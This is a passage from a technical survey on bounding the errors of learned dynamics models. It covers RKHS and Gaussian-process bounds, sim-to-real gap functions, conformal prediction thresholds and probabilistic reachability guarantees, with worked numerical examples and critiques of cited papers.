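Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) observe in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that rigorous bounds used to be too wide to be useful, so practitioners often replaced them with rules of thumb that break the guarantee. The paper's own bounds are much narrower but still require B. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* that every earlier SafeOpt implementation they know of set β to a constant, usually 2. In their numerical experiments, the true function went well outside bounds computed this way, even in fairly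 benign settings.

Fiedler and colleagues also argue that nobody can currently derive a reliable value of B from ordinary engineering knowledge. An engineer may know a motor's maximum force or a spring's stiffness, but no known method translates such facts into an RKHS norm. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) adds that evaluating the known formulas for the norm numerically generally yields only lower bounds. Fiedler and colleagues propose basing safety instead on a Lipschitz constant and a noise limit, which engineers can sometimes get from physics or detailed simulations.

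Tokmak and colleagues reply that Lipschitz constants are similarly hard to estimate, and that data can help determine B. Their method generates 1,000 random functions that agree with the measurements up to noise, calculates the norm of each, and chooses B near the top of the range. With more data, the random functions become more alike and B becomes tighter. In a test on 200 artificial functions, B was too small for two (1%), and the settings allowed a failure rate of 10%.

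The choice of B matters in practice. On a function whose norm was 5, SafeOpt tried unsafe settings with B = 1, and with B = 25 it was too cautious to find the best setting within the allowed trials. The estimated B avoided both problems.

The theorem behind this method assumes that the norm of the true function and the norms of the random functions are independent draws from the same distribution. *PACSBO* (2024), which describes an earlier version, instead assumes that the random functions' average norm is at least as large as the true function's norm. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody can sample from the distribution the true function comes from, and that their assumption amounts to a prior belief about that function. The test functions were random combinations of the same kernel, so the test does not show what happens when a real plant is rougher than the random functions.

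Fiedler and colleagues have the stronger argument about worst-case guarantees. Estimating B replaces a guess about one number with a guess about a distribution, and it can fail for the same reason as estimating L, because the measurements may all miss a steep region. But their alternative helps only when the Lipschitz constant comes from physics. If an engineer has to estimate it from samples, Tokmak and colleagues are right that little is gained.

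Another approach avoids B by assuming that f is a random draw from the Gaussian process. *Uniform Error Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression with Application to Safe Control* (2019) combines this assumption with a Lipschitz constant to bound the error for all states in a region, and allows normally distributed noise. A later version, *Uniform Error and Posterior Variance Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (2021), uses the Gaussian process to derive a Lipschitz constant that holds with a stated probability. The engineer no longer has to supply the constant, but the result depends entirely on the kernel. A kernel that describes slowly varying functions produces a small constant even if the plant varies quickly.

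*Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems within Prescribed Safe Sets* (2026) obtains L for the model error from a related property. The derivative of a Gaussian process with a sufficiently smooth kernel is also a Gaussian process, so the same data bound both the error and its partial derivatives. These bounds hold together with the same probability, and the paper uses the derivative bounds to calculate a Lipschitz constant for the whole safe set. This replaces the sampled slopes of Knuth and colleagues, but L is only as trustworthy as the assumptions behind the Gaussian process.

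How much an overly cautious choice of B widens the error bounds depends on the method. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) assumes a noise limit and uses optimisation to find the highest and lowest values that any function with a norm of at most B could take at a state while agreeing with the data. In one comparison, with data on a grid and a high noise level, doubling B widened the average gap between these values by only 20%, from 20.3 to 24.4. A standard Gaussian-process bound was already far wider, at 1,090, and doubling B nearly doubled it. With the optimised bounds, an engineer can therefore use a large safety factor where data are plentiful, but still has to know that the factor is large enough.

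### Learning the gap between a model and a simulator

If a model is accurate in some places and poor in others, a single δ for the whole domain is needlessly loose where it is accurate. In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a second network γ to output an error bound for each state and input. They compare a simple mathematical model with a detailed physics simulator, which serves as the plant.

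They run both from a grid of states and inputs and train γ until it is at least as large as the observed difference at every grid point. To cover the points in between, they add a margin. If every state is within a distance r of a grid state and every input within a distance q of a grid input, the difference between model and simulator is at most

γ(x, u) + L₁√(r² + q²) + L₂r + L₃q

Training enforces L₁, a Lipschitz constant of the network γ. L₂ and L₃ bound how quickly the true difference changes with the state and the input, respectively. Sangeerth and Jagtap describe the result as a formal guarantee for the entire state space, but it is only as certain as their estimates of L₂ and L₃, which they compute from samples using a method that Knuth and colleagues also built on.

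In their first example, a wheeled robot that could move in any direction had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. A controller designed for the mathematical model alone drove the simulated robot into an obstacle. After they added the error bound to the model as a disturbance and designed a new controller, the robot reached the target. In the second example, a pendulum had to stay within a range of angles, and again only the controller designed with the error bound succeeded.

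The wheeled robot also shows how large the margin can be. The network's output along the first axis was at most 0.11 at the grid points, but with the published constants the margin adds about 0.2, nearly all of it from L₁, which Sangeerth and Jagtap set to 10. The total can reach 0.3, which is as far as the model allows the robot to move along that axis in one time step. A smoother network would reduce the margin but would be less able to fit an error that varies from place to place.

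The example has only two state variables and two inputs, yet a square grid over them with the required spacing has roughly 460 million points. Data collection and training took about a day and a half. A simulator can supply that much data and start from any state, but a physical robot can do neither, and Sangeerth and Jagtap leave real hardware to future work. Their bound applies to a physical robot only if someone also bounds the difference between the robot and the simulator.

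Many simulators include random effects, so repeated runs from the same state differ. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) extend the method to such simulators in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* and test it on simulated versions of a small wheeled robot and a pendulum. The controller then meets its specification in the simulator with high confidence rather than certainty.

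## How does conformal prediction bound trajectory errors?

Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that bounds trajectory errors directly and works with any predictor. The engineer compares the model's predictions with complete recorded trajectories and finds an error size that new trajectories will rarely exceed. This avoids having to bound the vector-field error at every state and then use a growth rate to turn that into a bound on trajectories. It requires no Lipschitz constant and no limit on the noise. However, the bound is probabilistic rather than worst-case, and it applies only to trajectories that arise in the same way as the recorded ones.

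### From scores to a threshold

In split conformal prediction, the engineer divides the recorded trajectories into a training set and a calibration set and fits the model to the training set alone. For each calibration trajectory, the engineer starts the model at the recorded starting state, lets it predict the rest and condenses the prediction errors into one number, the score. If there are n calibration trajectories and the permitted miss rate is α, the threshold is the k-th smallest score, where

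k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

A new trajectory's score is then at most the threshold with a probability of at least 1 − α.

Suppose the score is the largest distance, in centimetres, between a robot's real and predicted positions, and ten calibration trajectories have the scores

0.8, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.7, 1.9, 2.2, 2.6, 3.1, 4.5

For 80% coverage, k is 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, rounded up to 9, so the threshold is 3.1 cm. For 90% coverage, k is 10 and the threshold is 4.5 cm. For 95% coverage, k is 11, but there are only ten scores, so there is no finite threshold. The engineer would need at least 19 trajectories.

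The proof requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, which means that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. If no two scores are equal, the new score is then equally likely to have any rank from first to eleventh. It is at most 3.1 exactly when it is among the nine smallest, because 3.1 is the ninth smallest calibration score, so the probability is 9/11, or about 82%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α by the choice of k. Ties can only raise it.

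This argument holds however accurate the model is. Even a neural ODE with a false attractor gets a valid threshold, though probably a large one. But the engineer has to finish training the model before calibration, and calibrate on trajectories that weren't used for training. Training reduces the errors on the trajectories it uses, so their scores tend to be smaller than those of new trajectories, and a threshold based on them would be too low.

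Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled pack are also exchangeable, although they are not independent. Trajectories recorded from a machine may not be exchangeable. If the machine's motor wears out, later trajectories tend to have larger errors, and the new trajectory always comes last. Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction* that data from dynamical systems typically violate exchangeability, partly because the states along a trajectory depend on one another.

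The usual solution is to treat a whole trajectory as one data point. If the engineer restarts the machine from a randomly drawn state for each trajectory, the trajectories can be independent even though the states within each one are not. This leaves far fewer data points. A thousand trajectories of 50 steps provide 1,000 scores rather than 50,000, and one long recording of a running machine is a single data point.

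### One threshold per step or one per trajectory

A trajectory has many errors, one for each state variable at each time step. Suppose an engineer calibrates a separate threshold for each of 50 steps, with 99% coverage at each. By the union bound, the probability that the error exceeds the threshold at one or more steps is at most 50 × 1% = 50%, so the guarantee for the whole trajectory is only 50%. The true coverage may be much higher, because a trajectory that exceeds the threshold at one step often exceeds it at the next too. To guarantee 95% for the whole trajectory this way, each step needs 99.9% coverage, which takes at least 999 calibration trajectories, compared with 19 for a single threshold with 95% coverage.

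Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) used separate thresholds in this way in *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*. They trained small neural networks, with three hidden layers of 20 or 32 units, to predict the next state of a simulated system, and chained the predictions to cover a whole trajectory. They calibrated a threshold for every state variable at every step and added these thresholds to the network's reachable set. They tested the method on a noisy version of the cruise control task, a noisy quadcopter with a neural network controller and a noise-free benchmark called Laubloomis. The last column of the table gives the smallest calibration set with which the rank argument and the union bound guarantee 99% coverage.

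| Simulated system | State variables | Time steps | Calibration trajectories | Minimum for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 40,000 | 29,999 |
| Quadcopter | 12 | 50 | 40,000 | 59,999 |
| Laubloomis | 7 | 200 | 160,000 | 139,999 |

For the quadcopter, the calibration set was too small to support the 99% guarantee that Hashemi and colleagues state. Even if each of the 600 thresholds is set to the largest of the 40,000 calibration errors, the guarantee is only 98.5%. The shortfall is small, but the numbers in the last column are a serious obstacle outside a simulator. Generating the quadcopter's calibration data took 273 seconds of computing, but a real quadcopter would have to make 40,000 five-second flights, about 56 hours in the air.

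A single score for the whole trajectory removes the need for the union bound. If the score is the largest error across all steps and variables, a score below the threshold means every error is below it. Coverage of 99% then requires at least 99 trajectories for each of the three systems, however many variables and steps it has.

*Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) later used such a score. The target was 99.99% coverage for a quadcopter simulated over 100 steps, with 20,000 calibration trajectories. Separate thresholds would have needed about 12 million calibration trajectories by the rank argument, and 24 million by the more cautious formula in the 2023 paper. Out of 300,000 further simulated trajectories, 99.99% had scores below the threshold.

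The engineer could also calibrate the error of a single prediction step and accumulate it over later steps, as in the Grönwall bound. Huang and colleagues, whose conformal method uses linear models, compared the two approaches on a system with five state variables. Over five steps, accumulating one-step errors made the final reachable set 11 times larger in volume than calibrating the error of the whole prediction. Accumulated bounds allow for the worst error in the most harmful direction at every step, which rarely happens in real trajectories.

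### Choosing the scale of each error

Taking the largest error works badly when some errors are naturally larger than others. Suppose a model's errors are typically about 0.1 at the first step and about 2 at the fiftieth. The largest error nearly always occurs late in the trajectory, so the threshold might be 4, and this bound would apply even at the first step. Normalisation avoids this by dividing each error by its typical size. A normalised threshold of 2 gives a bound of 0.2 at the first step and 4 at the fiftieth.

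Huang and colleagues take the typical size of each variable's error at each step to be its standard deviation. In a test where the noise was 20 times larger in one variable than in the other four, leaving out the normalisation made the final set 554 times larger in volume, or about 3.5 times wider per variable. The standard deviations have to come from the training trajectories. If they came from the calibration set, each calibration trajectory would affect its own score but a new trajectory would not, so the scores would no longer be exchangeable.

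The network's training can also choose the scales. In the 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues, each error has a weight, so the score is

R = max(α₁R₁, α₂R₂, …)

where each Rⱼ is the error of one state variable at one time step, and αⱼ is its weight. If the threshold is q, the bound on Rⱼ is q/αⱼ. The training procedure adjusts the weights together with the network to make the sum of these bounds as small as possible, with q kept close to the chosen quantile of the scores, for example the value that 95% of them stay below. Ordinary training minimises the mean squared error instead, which can leave a few trajectories with very large errors, and those determine the threshold. After training, a fresh set of trajectories is used to reduce each individual bound as far as possible without changing any trajectory's score. Calibration then requires yet another set.

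All of these bounds form a box centred on the prediction, with its sides parallel to the axes. If the errors of two variables are nearly always equal, they lie along a diagonal, and most of an upright box around them is empty. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2025) therefore centre the box on the average error and use principal component analysis to rotate it to match the directions in which the errors vary most. They also train many small networks, each of which predicts one part of the trajectory directly from the starting state, so that errors do not build up from one prediction to the next.

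Their largest example is a simulated car powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps, so each trajectory has 108,000 separate errors. They used 10,000 calibration trajectories to get 95% coverage, including an allowance for a small distribution shift. A separate threshold for each error would have required more than two million trajectories, even without that allowance.

The networks in these studies predict states at fixed time steps, so they are not neural ODEs. The rank argument also applies to a neural ODE, because the engineer only has to solve it from each recorded starting state and compare the solution with the recording. All three studies by Hashemi's group used trajectories from simulators, so a physical machine would need its own calibration or a limit on how much its trajectories differ from the simulated ones.

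### Average coverage and the calibration set actually drawn

The rank argument guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have drawn. If the one set the engineer did draw happens to contain unusually predictable trajectories, the threshold is too low, and coverage is below 95% every time that threshold is used.

The threshold often covers less than the target share of trajectories. With 100 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, k is 96, so the threshold is the fifth-largest score. It is too low whenever at most four of the 100 calibration scores exceed the value that exactly 95% of all possible trajectories stay below, which happens with probability 43.6%. Huang and colleagues calibrated 1,000 times on new simulated data and found that the ordinary threshold fell short in 44.2% of cases. Most of the shortfalls are modest, since coverage varies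 between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 10,000 trajectories, the standard deviation is only about 0.2 points.

A stricter version, based on work by Vladimir Vovk, uses a higher threshold so that coverage reaches the target with a stated confidence. The most cautious choice is the largest calibration score. It is too low only if all n scores are below s, which has probability 0.95ⁿ. For 95% confidence this probability must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 59. With 100 trajectories the engineer can use the second-largest score, which is too low with probability 3.7%. This matched the frequency Huang and colleagues observed. The calculation assumes independent trajectories, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

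The extra confidence makes the sets larger, but the increase shrinks as the calibration set grows. Compared with the ordinary threshold, the stricter one increased the volume of the final set by 39% with 59 trajectories, 27% with 100, 6% with 1,000 and 3% with 5,000.

High coverage targets require the stricter version even when the calibration set is large. For 99.99% coverage with 20,000 trajectories, as in the quadcopter study, the ordinary threshold is the second-largest score. In about 41% of random calibration sets, this threshold gives less than 99.99% coverage, and in about 9% the true miss rate is more than twice the intended 0.01%. About 30,000 trajectories would be enough to guarantee 99.99% coverage with 95% confidence.

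### What the engineer gives up

Accepting a small miss rate can make the sets much smaller than those of worst-case methods. Huang and colleagues compared their sets with those of matrix-zonotope reachability, which they gave the true noise limit. On the same 200 trajectories, the final matrix-zonotope sets were 2.6 times larger for one kind of noise and 47 million times larger for another, in which each of the five variables had independent noise. For the first kind of noise, both methods' sets contained all 10,000 test trajectories. But only the matrix-zonotope sets come with a proof that no trajectory within the noise limit can leave them.

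Conformal coverage is also an average over starting states, so it can be poor for particular ones. Suppose that, in the scalar example, 97% of trajectories start between −0.5 and 0.5 and the remaining 3% start at 1.2. Every trajectory that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 has a maximum error below 0.015. With 1,000 calibration trajectories and a 95% target, the threshold will almost certainly be below 0.015 too. The 95% guarantee still holds, even though every trajectory that starts at 1.2 goes to infinity.

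How much coverage varies with the starting state depends on the choice of score. On their five-variable linear system, Huang and colleagues also tested a score that measures how far a trajectory strays outside the set of states the model can reach, without comparing it with the prediction for its own starting state. The resulting sets contained 98.2% of trajectories when the starting states were spread evenly over a box, but only 62.1% when every trajectory started at a corner of the box. Trajectories from the middle have room to deviate before they leave the set, while those from the corners run along its edge. With prediction error as the score, 97.7% of the trajectories from the corners still scored below the threshold. That score depends on the starting state only through the model's error, which was small and linear in this system. In the scalar example, the model's error is very large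 at 1.2, and the same score gives no protection.

An engineer can divide the starting states into regions and calibrate each one separately. Each region then needs its own 59 trajectories for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, and the coverage within a region is still an average.

Rare events are a problem for the same reason. A fault that occurs in one trajectory in 10,000 has almost no effect on a 95% threshold and will probably not appear among 59 calibration trajectories. The engineer can ask for higher coverage, but the stricter version needs 2,995 trajectories to limit misses to one in a thousand and about three million to limit them to one in a million. The threshold also doesn't limit the size of the error when a trajectory misses, so the robot with a threshold of 3.1 cm might be off by 4 cm or by 4 metres.

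The stated probability applies to one run of fixed length. If the true coverage is 95%, a machine that makes 14 runs a day is more likely than not to exceed its threshold at least once that day. The planner built by Knuth and colleagues avoids this added risk because its guarantee covers all runs at once. But its Lipschitz estimates are harder to justify than exchangeability. An engineer can largely ensure exchangeability by choosing starting states at random and keeping the conditions the same.

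## What guarantee results when a statistical error bound is joined to a proof?

A conformal threshold limits how far the plant is likely to stray from the model's prediction for one starting state. Showing that the plant stays out of some region also requires knowing where the predictions for all starting states can go, which a reachability tool can prove. An engineer can combine the two by enlarging the model's reach tube by the threshold, or by putting a vector-field bound that holds with some probability into a differential inclusion. Both methods can produce a figure such as 95%, but it describes a different risk in each case.

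### Enlarging the model's reach tube

Huang and colleagues call their method Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability (CDDR). It splits the plant's state at time step k into a prediction and an error:

x(k) = x̂(k) + e(k)

The model is linear. To get the prediction for a recorded run, CDDR starts the model at the run's starting state and applies the recorded control inputs. To enclose the predictions for all possible runs, it passes the whole set of starting states and the whole set of allowed inputs through the model, which gives a nominal set Nₖ for each step. The score of a run is its largest normalised error over all steps and variables. For a threshold q, the enlarged set is

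Rₖ = Nₖ + Eₖ

where Eₖ is a box centred on zero. Its half-width in each variable is q times that variable's typical error at step k.

The theorem guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ over the choice of calibration runs, that a new run stays in Rₖ at every step with probability at least 1 − α. The model and the typical error sizes come from the training data alone, so the scores of the calibration runs and of a new run are independent draws from one distribution. The stricter conformal threshold then ensures, with confidence 1 − δ, that the new score is at most q with probability at least 1 − α. If the new score is at most q, every error lies in its box by the definition of the score. The new run's starting state and inputs lie in the sets that CDDR passed through the model, so its prediction lies in Nₖ. The plant's state is the prediction plus the error, so it lies in Rₖ.

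Probability enters only through the threshold. Any run with a score of at most q stays in the tube with certainty.

With 100 calibration runs and α = δ = 0.05, q is the second-largest score. A new score exceeds q with an average probability of 2/101, or about 2%, and in the tests 98.0% of new scores were below it. The tube contained even more of the runs, nearly 100%, because a run with a large error usually stays inside the tube unless its prediction is near the edge of the nominal set.

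Depending on the noise, the final matrix-zonotope sets had 2.6 times or 47 million times the volume of CDDR's, which is about 1.2 times or 34 times the width per variable. The larger gap arises because matrix-zonotope reachability multiplies the current set by every model that fits the data, so the uncertainty it adds grows with the set. With independent noise, its sets grew in volume by a factor of 3.1 million from the first step to the fifth, while CDDR's grew by a factor of 2.2. Using 200 trajectories instead of 30 shrank the final matrix-zonotope set by only 16%.

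But the matrix-zonotope sets also cover a noise sequence that pushes the system in the most harmful direction at every step. CDDR's sets can leave out this sequence because it is rare enough to fall in the 5% of runs they may miss.

### What a neural ODE has to supply

For nonlinear plants, Huang and colleagues fit a separate affine model (a linear one plus a constant) at each time step, using the states the recorded runs had reached by then. They tested this on a plant with two variables and a square-root term. The final set from a single linear model had 2.8 times the volume of theirs, and 67 times the volume when the square-root term was five times stronger.

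The proof also works for a neural ODE, because it uses only the definitions of the prediction, the nominal set and the error. But a neural ODE, unlike a linear model, does not map one zonotope exactly to another, so the engineer needs a sound tool to enclose its trajectories. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) presents one that handles continuous-time networks and computes many enclosures at once on graphics processors. If the enclosure is loose, the tube is larger but still valid.

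The enclosure must contain the predictions that the engineer used to calculate the scores. These predictions normally come from a numerical solver, while a reach tube for the neural ODE contains the exact solutions. The engineer can bound the solver's error and widen the tube by that bound. The enclosure must also cover every input the controller may choose, or be computed for the model and controller together.

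Calibration compares the model with the plant only at the recorded times. A neural ODE also makes predictions between those times, but the theorem doesn't cover the plant there. If the engineer knows that the plant never moves faster than v, and the recordings are h apart, widening the tube by vh/2 extends the guarantee to the times between recordings.

### A vector-field bound that may be wrong

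*On-The-Fly Control of Unknown Systems* (2020) instead constructs a differential inclusion from a single recorded trajectory, upper bounds on the plant's Lipschitz constants and a limit on the noise. The inclusion provably contains the unknown vector field, and the method over-approximates the inclusion's reachable set. If the Lipschitz bounds and the noise limit are correct, the result is certain.

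When an engineer estimates those bounds from samples, they are correct only with some probability, such as 0.93 for the planner built by Knuth and colleagues. A Gaussian-process bound likewise holds at every state at once with a chosen probability. This probability concerns the data used to derive the bound. Once fixed, the bound is either true or false for all later runs. If it is true, every run from every starting state stays in the tube as long as the plant stays in the valid domain. If it is false, no run has a guarantee, although the plant may still stay inside the tube.

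Suppose a system is run 1,000 times independently. If an enlarged tube covers exactly 95% of runs, about 50 will leave it, and the chance that none does is practically zero. With a vector-field bound that holds with probability 95%, there is at least a 95% chance that no run leaves the tube, but if the bound fails, all 1,000 might leave. The expected number of runs that leave the tube could be 50 in both cases.

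The company should expect occasional failures with the enlarged tube. But if even one run leaves the tube computed with the differential inclusion, that proves some assumption is false, and the company should stop relying on the bound for any of its machines.

CDDR also has this second kind of risk, because with probability up to δ its threshold is too low for every later run.

### "Every starting state" and "a random starting state"

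Reachability tools prove that the prediction from every starting state stays in the tube. Calibration shows that the plant probably stays close to the prediction when the starting state is random. Together they show that the plant probably stays in the enlarged tube when the starting state is random, but not that it stays there from every starting state.

In the scalar example with 3% of runs starting at 1.2, a verifier can prove that the model's trajectories decay towards zero from every starting state. The real system's runs from 1.2 still all diverge, and this does not contradict the 95% guarantee.

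A probabilistic vector-field bound instead guarantees, with probability 95%, that the plant stays in the tube from every starting state. A claim of intermediate strength is that, for each starting state, the plant stays in the tube with probability 95%. This rules out a starting state that always fails, but some starting states may still fail on any given occasion.

Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, rely on that intermediate claim. They train a neural network to predict the next state, together with a controller. They then draw N random starting states, predict one trajectory from each and surround it with a calibrated margin. A starting state passes if the surrounded trajectory avoids all unsafe states. If v is the fraction that pass, their theorem puts the probability that a random run is safe at no less than

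(v − √(ln(2/δ)/(2N))) (1 − α)(1 − δ)

α is the rate at which the margin fails to cover the error, δ is the permitted probability of drawing an unrepresentative sample of starting states, and the square-root term accounts for that possibility.

The theorem assumes a probability of at least 1 − α "for every fixed initial state". As printed, this is the probability that the prediction and its surrounding margin avoid the unsafe states, which doesn't involve the plant. The proof needs the plant's trajectory to lie within the margin. Split conformal prediction would not establish even this corrected assumption, because it guarantees coverage only for a random initial state.

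A plant without noise, such as the cart and pole in one of their benchmarks, shows why. The threshold is one of the calibration scores, so it is almost certainly smaller than the error at the starting state where the prediction error is largest. Across repeated calibrations, the margin will almost never contain the plant's trajectory from that state, which means its coverage there is close to zero instead of 1 − α.

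The assumption matters because the theorem multiplies the share of starting states that pass by 1 − α. If half the states pass and α is 10%, this gives 45% safe runs. But if all the misses fall among the states that passed, only 40% of runs may be safe. Misses can easily concentrate there because a wrong model may predict safety where the plant is unsafe. For example, the model −0.85x predicts decay from every starting state.

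Subtracting α instead of multiplying by 1 − α fixes this step. The δ should also move from the factor 1 − δ to a separate statement of confidence, because an unrepresentative sample makes the whole bound unreliable, and lowering the bound by 5% does not fix that.

These repairs change the result very little when most starting states pass. Ma and colleagues used α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and 2,000 starting states, for which the formula gives 0.83 even if every state passes. One version of their method leaves 900 runs for calibration, which puts the true miss rate below 11.7% with 95% confidence. Subtracting 0.117 from 0.97, the lower limit on the fraction of starting states that pass, gives 0.85 with 90% overall confidence. The error is more serious when few states pass. If the true fraction is 20%, multiplication gives 18% and subtraction gives 10%.

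In simulations of a cart and pole, the trained controller kept a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. Some of those methods matched it on drone tasks, but only because they had learned to keep the drone almost still.

### What the proof adds to testing

An engineer who can run the plant from random starting states could instead count the unsafe runs. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) recommends this kind of check, known as the holdout method, for estimated reachable sets, and it applies equally to a safety requirement. If none of M new runs fails, the failure probability is at most ln(1/β)/M with confidence 1 − β. For 2,000 safe runs and 95% confidence, this bound is 0.15%. With the settings Ma and colleagues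 use, their formula cannot guarantee more than 85.5% safe runs, however many starting states they check.

For a finished controller, one safety requirement and a fixed distribution of starting states, testing gives the stronger guarantee. CDDR needs 59 calibration runs for 95% coverage with 95% confidence. If all 59 were safe, they would be enough to show directly, with the same confidence, that 95% of runs are safe.

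The enlarged tube is more useful when the requirements may change. Its coverage does not depend on what counts as unsafe, so an engineer can check the same tube against a new obstacle without further runs. Ma and colleagues also use the margins during training to steer the controller towards behaviour that they can verify.

Adding a model does not always make the sets smaller. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) combines known dynamics with a calibrated bound on a learned perception component, and argues that purely statistical sets would be too conservative. In the linear experiment of Huang and colleagues, however, boxes fitted directly to the recorded states had only about a sixth of the volume of CDDR's sets and still contained 97.7% of new runs. CDDR's sets are larger because the nominal sets include every combination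 of starting state and input, including those that random runs rarely produce. The extra volume is useful when a new controller produces those combinations often.

### How failure probabilities add

The union bound also applies to a guarantee with several uncertain parts, whether or not their failures are independent. For a plant with noisy sensors, Huang and colleagues split a 5% miss rate into 4% for large prediction errors and 1% for large sensor errors. The 1% is divided among the six measurements in a run, so each may exceed its limit with a probability of only 0.17%. With 100 calibration runs, lowering the share for prediction errors from 5% to 4% means they must use the largest score as the threshold instead of the second-largest.

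The planner built by Knuth and colleagues uses three Lipschitz estimates, each of which fails with probability 0.025. Adding the failure probabilities guarantees that all three estimates hold with probability at least 0.925, even if they are not independent. If they are independent, multiplying the success probabilities gives 0.927, which is only slightly higher.

Risks that recur in each run are best added separately from those that affect all runs at once. Suppose a tool computes a tube that holds for the neural ODE with 99% confidence, and an engineer calibrates the error with α = δ = 0.05. Then, with 94% confidence, at least 95% of runs stay in the enlarged tube. Adding both kinds of risk together gives a probability of at most 11% that a single future run leaves it, but that figure doesn't show whether failures would be scattered or occur all together.

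Choosing a miss rate after looking at the data adds further risk. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares conformal prediction with the holdout method, which counts how many test samples fall outside a finished set. Conformal prediction requires a miss rate chosen in advance. Using the observed count instead requires dividing the permitted chance of failure among all the counts that might have occurred. With 1,500 samples, this raised the bound on the miss rate from 2.3% to 2.8%.

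### What high coverage can leave out

Coverage is the fraction of runs that end in a set, not the fraction of the reachable set that it contains. Suppose the plant of the scalar example starts anywhere between −0.5 and 1.005 with equal probability, so that only one start in 300 lies above 1. After 2.2 units of time, the reachable set extends from −0.06 to 2.29, because the plant moves away from 1 on both sides. A predicted set that ends at 1 contains 99.7% of the runs, but it covers less than half the length of the reachable set and misses every run that diverges to infinity.

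Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study when this can be ruled out. They measure accuracy by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true reachable sets, which is the greatest distance from any point of either set to the other set. A small miss rate limits this distance only if every part of the reachable set receives a reasonable share of the runs. They prove that every part does if the set of starting states has no thin spikes, the sampling does not neglect any part of that set, and the vector field has a known Lipschitz constant L.

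Even then, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to (e^(LT)/r)ⁿ, where T is the time horizon, r is the required accuracy and n is the number of state variables. In the worst case, no method that uses only the end points of random runs can do substantially better. With L = T = 1, a starting set with the volume of a ball of radius 1, an accuracy of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the lower bound is about 210 runs for two variables and 7.3 million for six. Doubling the time horizon multiplies the six-variable bound by about 400. By contrast, 59 runs are enough for 95% coverage with any number of variables.

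Choosing starting states by search instead of at random helps only somewhat. Liu and colleagues simulated robot arms using either random starting states or a search for states that extend the set. At the rates they measured, halving the error for an arm with four state variables takes about 12 times as many runs with random states, or 7 times as many with the search. With eight variables, it takes about 65 times as many with random states, or 23 times as many with the search.

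Dietrich and colleagues show in their 2025 paper why slightly enlarging a high-coverage set is not enough to remove the remaining risk. Suppose the starting states fill a ball of radius 1 evenly, and the distance by which a run overshoots the safe boundary changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states. If 1% of runs fail, the worst overshoot can be 0.1L with two state variables and 0.46L with six, because a ball with 1% of the volume has a radius of 0.46 in six dimensions. Reducing the worst overshoot to 0.1L in six dimensions would take at least a million samples. They also point out that anyone who knows L and can collect that many samples can spread them evenly and get a guarantee that doesn't involve probability.

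*Data-Driven Reachability analysis and Support set Estimation with Christoffel Functions* (2021) names the general lack of traditional soundness as the main disadvantage of estimating reachable sets from data. Calibration can even remove reachable states from an estimated set. In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues fitted an ellipse to 1,500 simulated end points of a chaotic Duffing oscillator. The ellipse had an area of about 19.5 and already contained nearly all new end points. Calibrating it for 95% coverage with 1,047 further samples reduced the area by 3.2 and cut off states that the oscillator does reach. A set can shrink when the engineer calibrates its boundary directly, because the threshold can then be negative. CDDR calibrates the size of an error, which is never negative, so its enlarged sets always contain the model's nominal sets.

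## Does the error bound survive a change of controller?

Engineers often fit a model to design a better controller, then run the plant with that new controller. The error bound, however, comes from recordings made under the old one, and conformal coverage applies only to trajectories generated in the same way as the calibration trajectories. A new controller can break this condition by taking the plant to states and inputs that the recordings do not cover. The condition can also fail if software chose the controller for its performance on the fitted model, because this favours controllers that take the plant where the model's errors make them look better than they are.

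### States the data did not cover

Suppose the plant in the scalar example has an input u, so that ẋ = −x + x³ + u, and the fitted model is ẋ = −0.85x + u. The engineer calibrates the model on runs that start between −0.5 and 0.5, with random inputs between −0.3 and 0.3. The plant stays in [−0.5, 0.5] during these runs, and the trajectory error never exceeds 0.05/0.85 ≈ 0.059, so any conformal threshold is at most that large.

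The engineer now wants to hold the state at 0.6. In the model, a constant input of 0.51 does this. In the plant, the inward pull x − x³ is never stronger than 0.385 for positive x, so an input of 0.51 always exceeds it. Starting from zero, the plant's state reaches infinity after about 5.4 units of time.

The worst-case bound of 0.05 on the vector-field error, by contrast, does not depend on the controller. Without input, the plant moves inward at a rate of at least 0.375 at either end of [−0.5, 0.5]. Any controller whose inputs stay within ±0.375 therefore keeps the plant in the interval and the trajectory error below 0.059.

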